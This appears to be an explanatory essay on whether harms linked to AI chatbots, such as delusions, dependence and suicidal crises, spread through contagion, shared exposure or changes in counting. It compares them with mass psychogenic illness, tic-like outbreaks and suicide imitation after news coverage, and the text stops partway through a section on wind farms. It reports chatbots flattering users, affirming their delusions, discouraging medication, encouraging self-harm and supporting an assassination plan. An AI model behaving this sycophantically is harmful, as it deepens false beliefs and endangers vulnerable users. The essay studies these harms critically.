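# Social contagion and the spread of psychological harm linked to AI chatbots

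## Individual harms and three reasons their number can seem to rise

Since 2025, doctors, journalists and support groups have described people who developed delusions, became dependent on a chatbot or went through a suicidal crisis during long conversations with one. The chatbots in these accounts, most often OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation plausibly. The media call the most striking cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. "AI-associated delusions" is the better term because most of the people concerned have delusions without hallucinations or disordered thought, as *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out. These delusions are false beliefs that a person holds with conviction and that begin or worsen in connection with chatbot use. Reports of such cases multiplied during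 2025, but it is much less clear whether the cases themselves did, and whether one person's case can bring on another's.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first cases to reach the psychiatric literature. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, took a prescribed stimulant, and had never been psychotic. She started using ChatGPT after a 36-hour stretch on call with too little sleep. Among more mundane queries, she tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him. But she kept supplying details about him through another sleepless night, and ChatGPT eventually listed his online traces and mentioned "digital resurrection tools". As her conviction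 grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." She was admitted to a psychiatric hospital hours later. Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

Her delusions returned three months later. By then her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had again lost sleep, and ChatGPT had switched to a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues concluded from the chat logs that the chatbot had helped to form her delusions the first time. The second time, the delusions arose largely without its encouragement, which the researchers count in favour of the view that the chatbot was incidental.

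Dependence often accompanies the delusions. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He turned down an antipsychotic partly on ChatGPT's advice, and wrote after recovering that he had become "vulnerable and dependent on the feedback" and had ignored family, friends and doctors. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were a more likely cause of his mania than the chatbot. The most detailed evidence on suicidal crises comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people with chatbot-related psychological harm. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users voiced thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The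 chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in just over half of these instances, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about a tenth. All 19 users had expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot.

### How one conversation can strengthen a false belief

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of what happens inside such conversations, starting with how chatbots are trained. Developers tune them partly on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the tuned model leans towards sycophancy, agreeing with its users and flattering them. If a user hints at a suspicion, the chatbot affirms it and perhaps adds a detail. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the suspicion more firmly in the next message. The chatbot generates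 each reply from the whole conversation so far, so the firmer statement shapes the next reply. Meanwhile, the user may come to prefer a companion that never rejects anyone to friends who might object, which leaves fewer people to say that the idea is wrong.

Dohnány and colleagues tested this in 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of a small OpenAI model played a user with some degree of paranoia and another copy played the chatbot. In the example in their preprint (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), the "user" begins by wondering whether coworkers had left them out of lunch on purpose. A third copy scored every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. A higher score for either side's message predicted a higher score for the other side's next message. No human took part, and the researchers set how the chatbot behaved, in some runs having it reinforce paranoia. The result is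 therefore some evidence of how such models respond to each other, but very little evidence about people.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it uses real conversations. It analysed chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, labelling each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influence each other fitted the data far better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the user. Delusional messages from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot's replies, but it faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. Users therefore seem to tend to start the delusion, while the chatbot's consistency with its own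 earlier messages sustains it.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this predictive result does not prove causation. Someone becoming manic would write increasingly strange messages with or without encouragement, and replies from a chatbot that only echoed them could still help a statistical model predict the next message. The sample also includes nobody who talked to a chatbot at similar length and stayed well.

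Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, showed with a mathematical model that the loop can occur even when the user is neither careless nor credulous. The user in their model updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She starts undecided, at 50 per cent, between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices one of the two, choosing at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever evidence best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and may invent that evidence.

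The user takes the chatbot to be impartial, so each reply multiplies her odds by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5) in favour of the side it supports. One reply supporting the false claim raises her confidence in it from 50 to 60 per cent, and a second raises it to 69. Once the replies for the claim outnumber those against it by twelve, she is more than 99 per cent sure. As she becomes surer of the false claim, she voices it more often and gets more support for it, which makes her surer still.

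Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user reached 99 per cent confidence in a false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in one round out of ten, and it happened half the time when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate, but not to the level of the impartial chatbot, because a selection of true facts can also mislead. Warning the user helped only partly. A warned user soon recognised constant flattery, but a chatbot that flattered in half its replies or fewer could still mislead her. Something similar happened to Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He began to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but kept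 spiralling.

The model can't be used to estimate how often any of this happens to real people, and being very sure of something false falls far short of psychosis. The user in the model also has no one else to ask. A sceptical friend would presumably slow her drift toward a false belief, and a friend who already held that belief would speed it up.

### What part the chatbot plays

Some cases that get the label don't fit this loop. Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous distinguished four roles for the chatbot in a 2026 article listed by the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The examples below come from the article's abstract.

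- Catalyst: it sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. A father's question about pi grew into more than 300 hours of conversation and delusions about formulas that could alter reality.
- Amplifier: it worsens symptoms that already exist. An Australian woman's early psychotic symptoms grew worse when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs.
- Co-author: it helps to develop a harmful story on which the user may act. A man broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow after his chatbot companion had encouraged an assassination plan.
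- Object: the delusion is about the chatbot. A Florida man's grief at losing access to his ChatGPT persona ended in a fatal encounter with the police.

Any claim about cause depends on which role the chatbot played. In Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, Torous imagines a person in the early stages of schizophrenia who believes a chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot is the object of the delusion, and taking it away would probably not stop the illness. Torous thinks true catalyst cases are very rare. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025), Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson go further and treat the whole phenomenon as familiar illness in a contemporary form, though they grant that a machine that answers makes collusion easier than a television did. Ms. A's case could fit more than one role. Her first episode looks like a catalyst case if one sets aside the stimulant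 and the lost sleep. In her second, she believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone, which makes it the object.

Several of these writers compare the loop to *folie à deux* ("madness of two"), in which two people in a close relationship come to share a delusion. In the classical picture, which goes back to the French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret, one partner has more influence and the pair live cut off from anyone who might correct them (*Speaking to no one*). Psychiatric classification has since largely dropped the term.

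The isolation and mutual reinforcement in *folie à deux* apply well to a person alone with a chatbot, but the transmission does not. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) object in *Characterizing the spiral* that the chatbot has no beliefs and brings no ready-made delusion to the conversation, so there is no dominant partner to pass one on, and the user and chatbot build up the belief together. They also note that nobody has yet established in any reported case that a chatbot caused a delusion. In classical *folie à deux*, a delusion spreads from one person to another, whereas a delusion that grows between one person and a chatbot has so far not spread to anyone else.

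### Contagion, shared exposure and ascertainment

Suppose a town has 10,000 chatbot users and one clinic. The clinic has been recording two cases of AI-associated delusions a month, and one month it records eight.

The extra cases may be due to social contagion, in which a belief, behaviour or symptom becomes more likely in one person because another person has it. Suppose a woman in the town comes to believe that her chatbot has woken up, and posts the conversations in a local online group. A neighbour who had only ever asked his chatbot for recipes copies her questions, gets similar answers, and within weeks believes the same thing. The loop still occurs within his own conversation, but her posts prompted it, and he would have stayed well if she had.

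Cases can also rise through shared exposure, in which one cause reaches many people separately and nothing passes between them. For example, if a developer changes a model overnight and it starts flattering everyone, six people who have never met or read about each other might fall ill in the same month. Their delusions may be very similar because the same model gave them similar responses, so a resemblance between cases is weak evidence that one led to another. An increase in the number of people using chatbots would also raise the count, even if the risk to each user stayed the same.

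The remaining possibility is that no more people are falling ill than before, but more cases are being recognised. For example, after a local paper runs an article on "AI psychosis", a clinic's doctors may start asking new patients about chatbots, and a mother may recognise in the article what happened to her son last winter. This is a change in ascertainment, the process by which people notice, label and count cases. Torous suspects that this explains much of the apparent rise. He expected a wave of patients after reading the news but never saw one, and he complains that any case involving AI now gets the label.

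All three can happen in the same month. The update could make three residents ill, and one of them could post her conversations, which the newspaper then reports. After reading the article, doctors might start looking for cases and a few curious readers might try her prompts. To work out how many of the eight cases each explanation accounts for, an investigator would need to know when each illness began, who had been in contact with whom, what each person had read, and whether the clinic had counted cases the same way throughout.

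Real data seldom include all of that. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered through a web form between August 2025 and February 2026. Of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm, most put it between April and September 2025. Shared exposure could explain the cluster, because in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, and in the same month ChatGPT gained a memory that carried over between chats. Morrin and colleagues mention growing use as another possibility. Ascertainment may also have contributed, since a form that opens in August 2025 tends to attract people whose trouble is recent. Relatives, partners and friends were also more likely than the affected people to describe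 a loss of insight, by 38 percentage points. The accounts provide little evidence about contagion, because the form for relatives and friends had no question on whether the person had picked up the belief, or the way of prompting the chatbot, from somebody else.

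## How symptoms spread through a group without a physical cause

In mass psychogenic illness, real symptoms spread through a group and no physical agent, such as a germ or poison, explains them. People faint, shake or struggle for breath without meaning to. Such outbreaks are not especially rare. Neurology Reviews' *Mass Psychogenic Illness* (2018) describes a British study of 280 randomly chosen chemical incidents from 2007 and 2008. The researchers judged 19 of them to be probable or highly probable mass psychogenic illness, which was 16 per cent of the incidents in which anyone reported symptoms.

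These outbreaks are useful here because investigators have to tell them apart from gas leaks and infections, which means separating contagion from shared exposure. Doctors have worked on this problem for a long time.

### How an outbreak builds

Many outbreaks start in a group that is already under strain. *A case report of mass conversion disorder associated with a local spirit* describes one at a school in eastern Nepal, where everyone affected was an adolescent girl under heavy academic stress. Someone then falls ill in front of the others, and a believable explanation for the illness makes everyone present think they are in danger too. The explanation in Nepal came from stories about a young girl's alleged murder near the school, while in Western schools people more often blame a strange smell.

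People who think they may be next start checking their bodies for symptoms. They usually find some, because mild headaches and dry throats are common and fear causes dizziness and breathlessness. This step overlaps with the nocebo effect, in which the expectation of harm produces symptoms. Their symptoms tend to match those they have seen in others. At a London school in 1907, a girl with a paralysed left arm returned to class after breaking her right arm, and within days three other children had lost the use of their left arms. Ambulances, evacuations and reporters then seem to confirm the danger, and more people start checking themselves. Researchers have reconstructed this sequence after the event, and few outbreaks show every step clearly.

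The speed at which symptoms spread varies a great deal. Wessely (1987), in *Mass hysteria*, reviewed the literature and concluded that there were two syndromes. In the anxiety type, acute anxiety spreads rapidly by sight, mostly among schoolchildren without prior tension. They recover well once adults separate them. *Mass hysteria among schoolchildren. Early loss as a predisposing factor* (1982) describes a school assembly in a Boston suburb in 1979, where 34 of 224 pupils were hospitalized with dizziness, overbreathing and nausea, and their symptoms stopped suddenly. The motor type involves abnormal movements, such as twitching or shaking. It can affect people of any age, needs prior tension, and spreads gradually from identifiable first cases. *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* (Martindale and Mink, 2022) explains that the anxiety type typically passes within 24 hours, while the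 motor type develops over weeks or months.

Some outbreaks don't fit this division. Ali-Gombe, Guthrie and McDermott studied 156 Nigerian schoolgirls whose symptoms had features of both types. In *Mass Hysteria* (1996), they argued that this overlap weakens the case for two separate syndromes.

### A smell of petrol in Tennessee

The best-known modern investigation, *Mass Psychogenic Illness Attributed to Toxic Exposure at a High School* (Jones, Craig and colleagues, 2000), concerns a school of 1,825 students in McMinnville, Tennessee. On the morning of 12 November 1998, a teacher noticed a smell like petrol in her classroom and soon had a headache, nausea and shortness of breath. Several of her students then developed similar symptoms. Someone sounded the fire alarm, and many students and staff watched emergency crews from three counties arrive and ambulances take the teacher and several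 students away. That day, 100 people went to the emergency room, and the hospital kept 38 of them overnight. The school reopened four days later. The day after that, more students fell ill and another 71 people went to the emergency room.

Investigators took over 220 air samples, surveyed the area from the air and explored nearby caves. They found no toxic source, and the patients' blood and urine tests showed nothing unusual. A gas was also an unlikely explanation for the pattern of illness. Those affected had been in 36 classrooms with several independent ventilation systems, and they used more than 30 different words for the smell. Two people became ill while visiting students in the hospital.

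A month later, Jones and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 284 students in 16 classrooms, including 71 who had been ill. The last column below gives the relative risk, the proportion ill in the first group divided by the proportion ill in the second.

| Factor | Ill, with the factor | Ill, without it | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw another ill person | 42 of 106 (40%) | 29 of 178 (16%) | 2.43 |
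| Knew that a classmate was ill | 47 of 103 (46%) | 24 of 181 (13%) | 3.44 |
| Noticed an odour | 44 of 90 (49%) | 27 of 194 (14%) | 3.51 |
| Female | 55 of 166 (33%) | 16 of 118 (14%) | 2.44 |

This pattern is consistent with an illness that spread by sight and word of mouth, but the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Some students may have seen others ill only because they fell ill themselves and went to a hospital full of ill students. The students were also recalling events after weeks of intense news coverage. Jones and colleagues did not adjust each factor for the others. Girls were more likely to fall ill, so if girls mostly had female friends, they would have known more ill classmates even without contagion. I would put more weight on the finding that a student's location before the alarm made no difference to the risk, which is hard to explain if a gas caused the illness.

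### Le Roy, 2011–12

An outbreak at a high school in Le Roy, a town in western New York, was of the motor type and spread much more slowly. According to SciTechDaily, the first student developed involuntary movements and noises in May 2011, the second developed them in September, and eight students had them by the end of October. By January 2012 there were 19 cases, 18 of them girls.

The state health department investigated the first 12 patients, all girls, and found no infection or environmental cause, as The Epidemiology Monitor's *New York State Health Department Investigators Conclude Outbreak Of Tic Disorders* reports. No staff had fallen ill, and the cases had started over too long a period to fit a poison or an infection. The investigators identified significant life stress in 11 of the 12 girls. Jonathan Mink, a neurologist whose centre saw most of the patients, found clear stressors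 in only 10 of the eventual 19, so estimates of prior stress evidently depend on who investigates and how thoroughly.

Many of the girls had posted videos or detailed descriptions of their symptoms online. Doctors had long thought that mass psychogenic illness needed what Mink calls "line-of-sight transmission", but Mink suspects that these posts and the national news coverage helped to spread it. The Le Roy cases can't show whether they did, because the students also saw one another at school. Martindale and Mink add that the students did not start out as one social group but formed one around their symptoms. Owens reported in *Department of Health says two new Le Roy students report tic-like symptoms* that two more students had tic-like symptoms in the next school year, when the school, on medical advice, asked journalists to stay away.

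### Tic-like behaviours and the first large outbreak carried by video

Tourette syndrome, the best-known tic disorder, usually begins at about age five or six with simple tics such as blinking and develops over years. It is three to four times as common in boys as in girls. During the COVID-19 pandemic, clinics around the world began to see teenagers and young adults, most of them female, whose symptoms had instead developed within hours or days. They made large arm movements and shouted phrases and obscenities, and some hit themselves. Doctors call these symptoms functional tic-like behaviours. They resemble tics and are involuntary, but they are functional, meaning that no known neurological disease accounts for them.

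At one children's tic clinic, the share of patients with functional tic-like behaviours rose from 2 per cent in 2018 to 36 per cent in 2021, according to *Update on the Pathophysiology and Management of Tics* (Casaletto, Morse and colleagues, 2026). In a registry covering several clinics, the share of referrals rose from 1–5 per cent to 20–35 per cent. *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026) covers 39 studies, including one from Boston in which new cases rose from 2 before the pandemic to 17 after it began.

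Social media soon came under suspicion. On TikTok, videos with the hashtag #tourette had 4.9 billion views by the time Martindale and Mink wrote, and one popular creator, Evie Meg, who has disclosed a diagnosis of functional neurological disorder, had 14 million followers. Specialists who assessed popular videos found that the symptoms shown were mostly unlike typical Tourette syndrome but resembled those of the new patients. Casaletto and colleagues mention six teenage girls who had all watched the same British TikTok creator before their symptoms began, some of whom made that creator's particular movements and sounds.

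The patients whose symptoms most closely matched those of a named person were in Germany. In February 2019 Jan Zimmermann, who says he has Tourette syndrome, launched a YouTube channel called *Gewitter im Kopf* ("thunderstorm in the brain"), which gained a million subscribers in under three months. That June, German neurologists noticed a sharp rise in patients whose movements and phrases resembled his. *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, 2022) describes 32 such patients from the researchers' clinic in Hanover. The symptoms had begun abruptly in 27 of them. Patients had an average of about 12 complex movements and 19 complex vocal symptoms, and most of the common ones also appeared in Zimmermann's videos. The researchers therefore regard him as a "virtual" index case, a first case whom the others encountered on a screen.

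Some of this overlap is weak evidence of Zimmermann's influence, because the most frequent word was *Arschloch* ("asshole"), a common insult that patients could have learned elsewhere, and the researchers already suspected his influence before they made the comparison. The food words are stronger evidence, since seven of the thirteen patients who shouted them shouted *Pommes* ("French fries"), as Zimmermann did. But Fremer and colleagues included only patients who had seen such videos, so their series cannot show that viewers were more likely to fall ill than other people.

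The sex of the patients is a better clue. In an international registry of 294 cases, 87 per cent were female, whereas half of the Hanover patients were male, as were 8 of 13 in another German series. In a survey of 9,253 people in Germany, most of those who reported such symptoms were also male, though the survey relied on self-reports and none of those reporting symptoms had a formal diagnosis. A popular male model for the symptoms would explain this pattern better than pandemic stress, which gives no obvious reason for Germany to differ from its neighbours.

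### Stress, earlier tics and referral

Lockdowns cannot have set off the Hanover outbreak, because 19 of the 32 patients developed symptoms before COVID-19 reached Germany. They could still have enlarged it, and they probably mattered more elsewhere. In a Danish clinic's first series of patients, 62 per cent of those with an immediate trigger named something related to the pandemic. Lockdowns also gave isolated teenagers more time to watch videos, so stress and imitation may well have acted together.

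Outside Germany, the evidence that videos played a part is less consistent. All of the first patients in Calgary, Canada, had seen tic videos, compared with 57 per cent in the international registry and 18 per cent in Sydney. In Denmark, 27 of the first 28 patients had seen them. A later Danish series included 23 of those patients and 30 new ones, and only 30 of the 53 had seen such videos. Unless the clinic had changed its questions, that means at most 8 of the new patients had seen them. Either videos mattered most early on or they were never as necessary as the first reports suggested.

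Many healthy teenagers had watched the same videos, so these percentages mean little without a comparison group. *Functional tic-like behaviours during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Prato, Saia and colleagues, 2023) compared two groups of patients at a clinic in Catania, Italy. Four of the 11 patients with functional symptoms (36%) had watched an influencer with tic-like behaviours, compared with 21 of the 232 patients with ordinary tic disorders (9%). But Gary and colleagues report that when Berg and colleagues in Calgary compared 35 patients with functional symptoms to Tourette patients and healthy people, they found no significant difference in exposure to tic content or in suggestibility. Both studies had few patients with functional symptoms, but the Calgary result is still evidence against the view that watching the videos was the main thing that set these patients apart.

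Some patients may have picked up their symptoms from people they saw in person. *Functional Tic-like Behaviors* (Cavanna, Spini and colleagues, 2024) describes eight girls at one Minnesota high school who developed tic-like behaviours in autumn 2021. All eight had seen such behaviour in person, and three had seen it on social media. (Gary and colleagues report the online share inconsistently, as 38 per cent in one place and 63 per cent in another.) The investigators thought direct contact between the girls was probably the cause.

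Undiagnosed Tourette syndrome explains some patients' earlier tics but not the outbreak, because most patients did not have Tourette syndrome. Fifteen of the 32 Hanover patients met the criteria for it, four of whom learned this only at the clinic, and the share in the international registry was 19 per cent. Even in Hanover, functional symptoms were dominant in every patient. Earlier tics seem more like a vulnerability, since children with Tourette syndrome are known to pick up new tics from one another at camps.

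Referral bias is harder to dismiss. Apart from the Minnesota cluster, almost all the case series come from specialist clinics, whose patients are sent by worried parents and family doctors. Specialists had also been missing functional cases for years, so the count was bound to rise once doctors knew what to look for. Between 2002 and 2021, the Hanover clinic saw 71 patients with both Tourette syndrome and functional symptoms, excluding those linked to social media. Nearly half had been labelled "treatment-resistant" Tourette cases. One in ten had undergone deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, before anyone recognised the functional symptoms.

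Two findings suggest that extra clinic visits and relabelled diagnoses don't fully explain the rise. In Boston, the number of new patients with ordinary tics stayed flat, at 114 before the pandemic and 112 after it began, while functional cases rose from 2 to 17. A general increase in clinic visits would have raised both numbers, and relabelling alone should have lowered the first. The Boston numbers are small, but Cavanna and colleagues also cite a population-based study in England that found a more than fourfold increase in teenage girls developing tic-like behaviours. So the rise was probably real, and video shaped the symptoms and set off at least some of the cases. Nobody has worked out what share of the cases would have happened without the videos.

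### Recovery and decline

The Hanover team followed up 30 of 53 patients after an average of 26 months. Seven had no symptoms left, 16 were much better and none was worse. Patients who had changed their social media use did no better or worse than the others, which suggests that videos may help start the symptoms without being needed to maintain them. With 30 patients, though, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

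Results elsewhere are more mixed. In Calgary, 83 patients improved on average over a year, but between 19 and 25 per cent got worse in each six-month period. About two-thirds of 43 adolescents in London improved or recovered, but the share with other functional symptoms, such as seizure-like attacks, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Prato and colleagues state in their abstract that tic severity changed significantly over 12 months, but their results give a p-value of 0.18, well above the usual threshold for significance. Gary and colleagues found no study that followed patients forward in time alongside a comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is due to treatment. In a Boston series, about three-quarters of patients improved, largely regardless of which treatment they had.

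The surge appears to be over. Casaletto and colleagues report that cases at one large clinic peaked in 2022, though doctors still diagnose new ones. The decline does little to distinguish between the explanations, because stress eased as schools reopened, which would have reduced cases whether or not copying also fell. Researchers have also published less on the subject recently, so some of the apparent decline may reflect less reporting.

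### What carries over to chatbot harms

The Hanover patients in the German outbreak seem to have copied a man on a screen, so symptoms can spread without physical company. The fact that many people are alone when they develop delusions with a chatbot therefore doesn't rule out contagion. Prior strain is another similarity between the two kinds of case. Ms. A, the medical professional whose delusions followed nights without sleep, was under strain beforehand, like the patients described here.

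A viewer can pick up a twitch or a shouted word from a short video without becoming convinced of anything, but a delusion requires conviction, often against the objections of family and friends. The closest parallel in these outbreaks is the shared explanation for the symptoms. In McMinnville, 67 of the 99 ill people who answered a question about the cause blamed fumes or other toxic substances at the school. More than a month later, after officials had publicised the normal test results, rumours of a cover-up persisted. Few psychiatrists would call this false belief a delusion, because the fear was reasonable and many neighbours shared it. I think it is decent evidence that an idea such as "my chatbot has woken up" could spread in this way, but very weak evidence that psychosis could.

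Matching symptoms, the best evidence of social contagion in the tic cases, are also weaker evidence when chatbots are involved. If a German teenager starts shouting *Pommes*, it is reasonable to suspect the influence of Zimmermann's YouTube channel, where he shouts the same word. But two chatbot users with matching delusions may have developed them separately while using the same model. Chatbot replies can also spread symptoms between people, as Zimmermann's videos did, once a user posts them.

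A better clue is a feature, like the sex ratio in Germany, that depends on whom people are copying and that the technology alone would not produce. If users of the same model in two countries developed different delusions, each matching a story popular only in that country, the model could hardly explain the difference. Records of who had been in contact with whom would be better still, but Gary and colleagues found that hardly anyone had examined patients' social networks, even for tic-like behaviours.

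## How news coverage can itself produce cases

A news report about a chatbot-linked suicide or delusion might produce new cases in three ways. A reader may imitate the act, may feel the harm because they expect it, or may adopt the name for the harm and see themselves or a relative differently. The report gives readers only a few facts about a stranger and an explanation of what went wrong, which is much less than the German patients who copied Jan Zimmermann's movements got from watching him on video. The evidence for the three ways varies greatly in quality, and each could increase only some of the harms linked to chatbots.

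### Imitation after news of a suicide

The imitation effect is a rise in suicides or similar acts after publicity about one. Researchers also call it the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. The novel's hero kills himself, and people at the time blamed the book for a wave of suicides among young men.

*The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (Phillips, 1974) examined newspaper stories about suicide in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 1968. Suicides rose immediately after a story appeared. The rise was larger when the story got more publicity, and it occurred mainly in the area where newspapers had publicised it. This local pattern is particularly hard to explain without imitation, because a nationwide cause would also have raised suicides in places where the story got little publicity.

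*Imitation and Suicide* (1984) extended the earlier data to 1977 and again found that suicides rose after stories about the suicides of prominent people, but it raised another explanation. Suicides tend to rise during economic downturns, possibly including those of prominent people. A recession could therefore produce both the news stories and the rise that follows them.

The best summary of the later research is a 2020 meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*. Its main results come from 20 studies that compared suicides before and after media reports. A rate ratio of 1.13 means 113 deaths for every 100 expected without the reports.

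| Coverage and outcome | Studies | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity suicide, all suicides afterwards | 14 | 1.13 (1.08–1.18) | 28 days |
| Celebrity suicide, later suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18–1.44) | 28 days |
| Any reporting on suicide, per additional article | 5 | 1.002 (0.997–1.008) | 1 day |

The celebrity effect was larger for entertainers (1.17) than for other well-known people (1.08), as one would expect if readers imitate people they identify with. The true average may be somewhat below 13 per cent, because small or null results seem to be missing from the published studies. Three of the 14 studies concerned the actor Robin Williams, and leaving out two of them lowered the ratio to 1.10. None of the study designs can prove causation, but the timing in some countries makes a slow cause such as a recession unlikely. Ha and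 Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, found that suicides in South Korea rose by an average of 16.4 per cent within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide. People also reacted more strongly when the celebrity was of their own gender.

The near-zero result for general reporting offers limited reassurance, because it describes one extra article of any kind, and the searches behind it could pick up harmless or even helpful articles along with harmful ones. If the effect multiplies with each article, ten extra articles would be associated with about 2 per cent more suicides, though the data are compatible with anything from 3 per cent fewer to 8 per cent more.

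### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

On 31 March 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl who kills herself and leaves recordings for the people she blames. The series is fiction, but the debate about its effects shows how hard it is to trace a rise in suicides to one story.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, analysed monthly suicides in the United States from 2013 to 2017. In April 2017 the rate among 10- to 17-year-olds was 29 per cent higher than the trend and the season would predict. The researchers estimated 195 additional deaths in that age group by the end of the year. They found no significant rise among adults and no change in homicides, which they had included to check for a broader cause. However, the rise was significant only among boys, although the researchers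 had expected girls to be affected most because the main character is a girl.

Niederkrotenthaler, who also led the meta-analysis, published a 2019 study with Stack and other colleagues that used national death records going back to 1999 and looked at 10- to 19-year-olds over three months. They found 66 more suicides than expected among males (a 12.4 per cent rise) and 37 more among females (21.7 per cent). Two teams using the same national database therefore disagreed about which sex the series had affected more.

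Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, removed the long-term trend from the monthly figures and found the same rise among boys in April, but also an equally large one in March, before the series was released. Romer also objected that the forecast used to calculate the 195 deaths assumed suicides would stay nearly flat in 2017, although they rose by 20 per cent that year among young men aged 15 to 19. Romer found a small April rise among girls that had not begun in March, but it was not statistically significant.

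Bridge and colleagues replied that boys could identify with the girl's distress too. They also noted that Netflix had begun showing a trailer on 1 March, which could explain that month's result. Romer answered that no contagion researcher would expect advertising a series to have as large an effect as the series itself. Romer's argument is stronger. Comparing suicides with homicides can rule out causes that raise all violent deaths, but not a trend in suicide alone, so the figure of 195 probably includes many deaths that would have happened anyway. The series may still have had a smaller effect, particularly among girls. A later review of 27 articles on the series, *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, found reports of both harm and benefit, and methods too weak to establish cause.

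### What this predicts for chatbot-linked suicides

No published study appears to have measured whether suicides rise after news coverage of a suicide linked to a chatbot. Some newsrooms already take precautions. Deutsche Welle, for example, warns of copycat reactions in its story on the subject.

Most people in these stories were unknown to the public before they died, so the 13 per cent figure for celebrities is probably too high for a typical story. The near-zero figure for general reporting may be too low, because a story about one person's last conversations gives readers someone to identify with. Reporting guidelines also advise against attributing a suicide to a single factor, as stories that blame only the chatbot do.

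Even a rise as large as the 13 per cent linked to coverage of celebrity suicides would be hard to detect. In the years before *13 Reasons Why*, an average of 116 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide each month. A 13 per cent rise would mean about 15 more deaths, but chance alone typically moves a monthly count of that size by about 11 in either direction. So if suicides in this age group did not visibly rise after a heavily covered case, that would be very weak evidence that nobody had imitated it.

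Someone who imitates a reported suicide may never have used a chatbot. Imitation could therefore raise the number of suicides without raising the number linked to chatbots, unless the story also led readers in crisis to confide in a chatbot. If chatbot-linked suicides did increase after a widely covered story, the reason might be that families and investigators had started to check chat histories.

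News coverage could plausibly cause more suicidal crises through imitation, mainly among people who are already vulnerable. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues note that media stories about suicide worsen mood most in people who have previously contemplated it, and that about 4 per cent of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year. Imitation is not a plausible way for delusions to spread, because a news report about a man who thought his chatbot was a god usually presents the belief as false and the man as ill, which gives readers a reason not to adopt it. Imitation is also unlikely to spread dependence, which develops through repeated use.

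### Expecting to be harmed

Warning people about something harmless can make them ill. Complaints about wind farms are an unusually clear example of this nocebo effect. Turbines produce infrasound, sound too low in pitch to hear at the levels involved. Reviews have found no good evidence that it harms anyone, and ocean waves, traffic and the human body produce it too.

Commercial wind farms had operated in Australia since 1987, at first with few health objections. According to *Fomenting Sickness*, the claim that they made people sick arrived there in 2004, when a country doctor in Victoria repeated what a British doctor had told the press. The Victorian doctor's evidence was an unpublished survey of 25 residents. The claim spread widely after 2009, when the American physician Nina Pierpont promoted her self-published book *Wind Turbine Syndrome*, which listed the symptoms that people near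 turbines should expect.

In *The Pattern of Complaints about Australian Wind Farms* (2013), Chapman, St. George and colleagues reasoned that if turbines caused illness, complaints should appear near all large wind farms and soon after they opened, whereas if fear caused it, complaints should follow campaigns against wind farms. They asked the owners of all 51 Australian wind farms about complaints, checked the answers against public inquiries, press coverage and court documents, and used the larger number when the sources differed.

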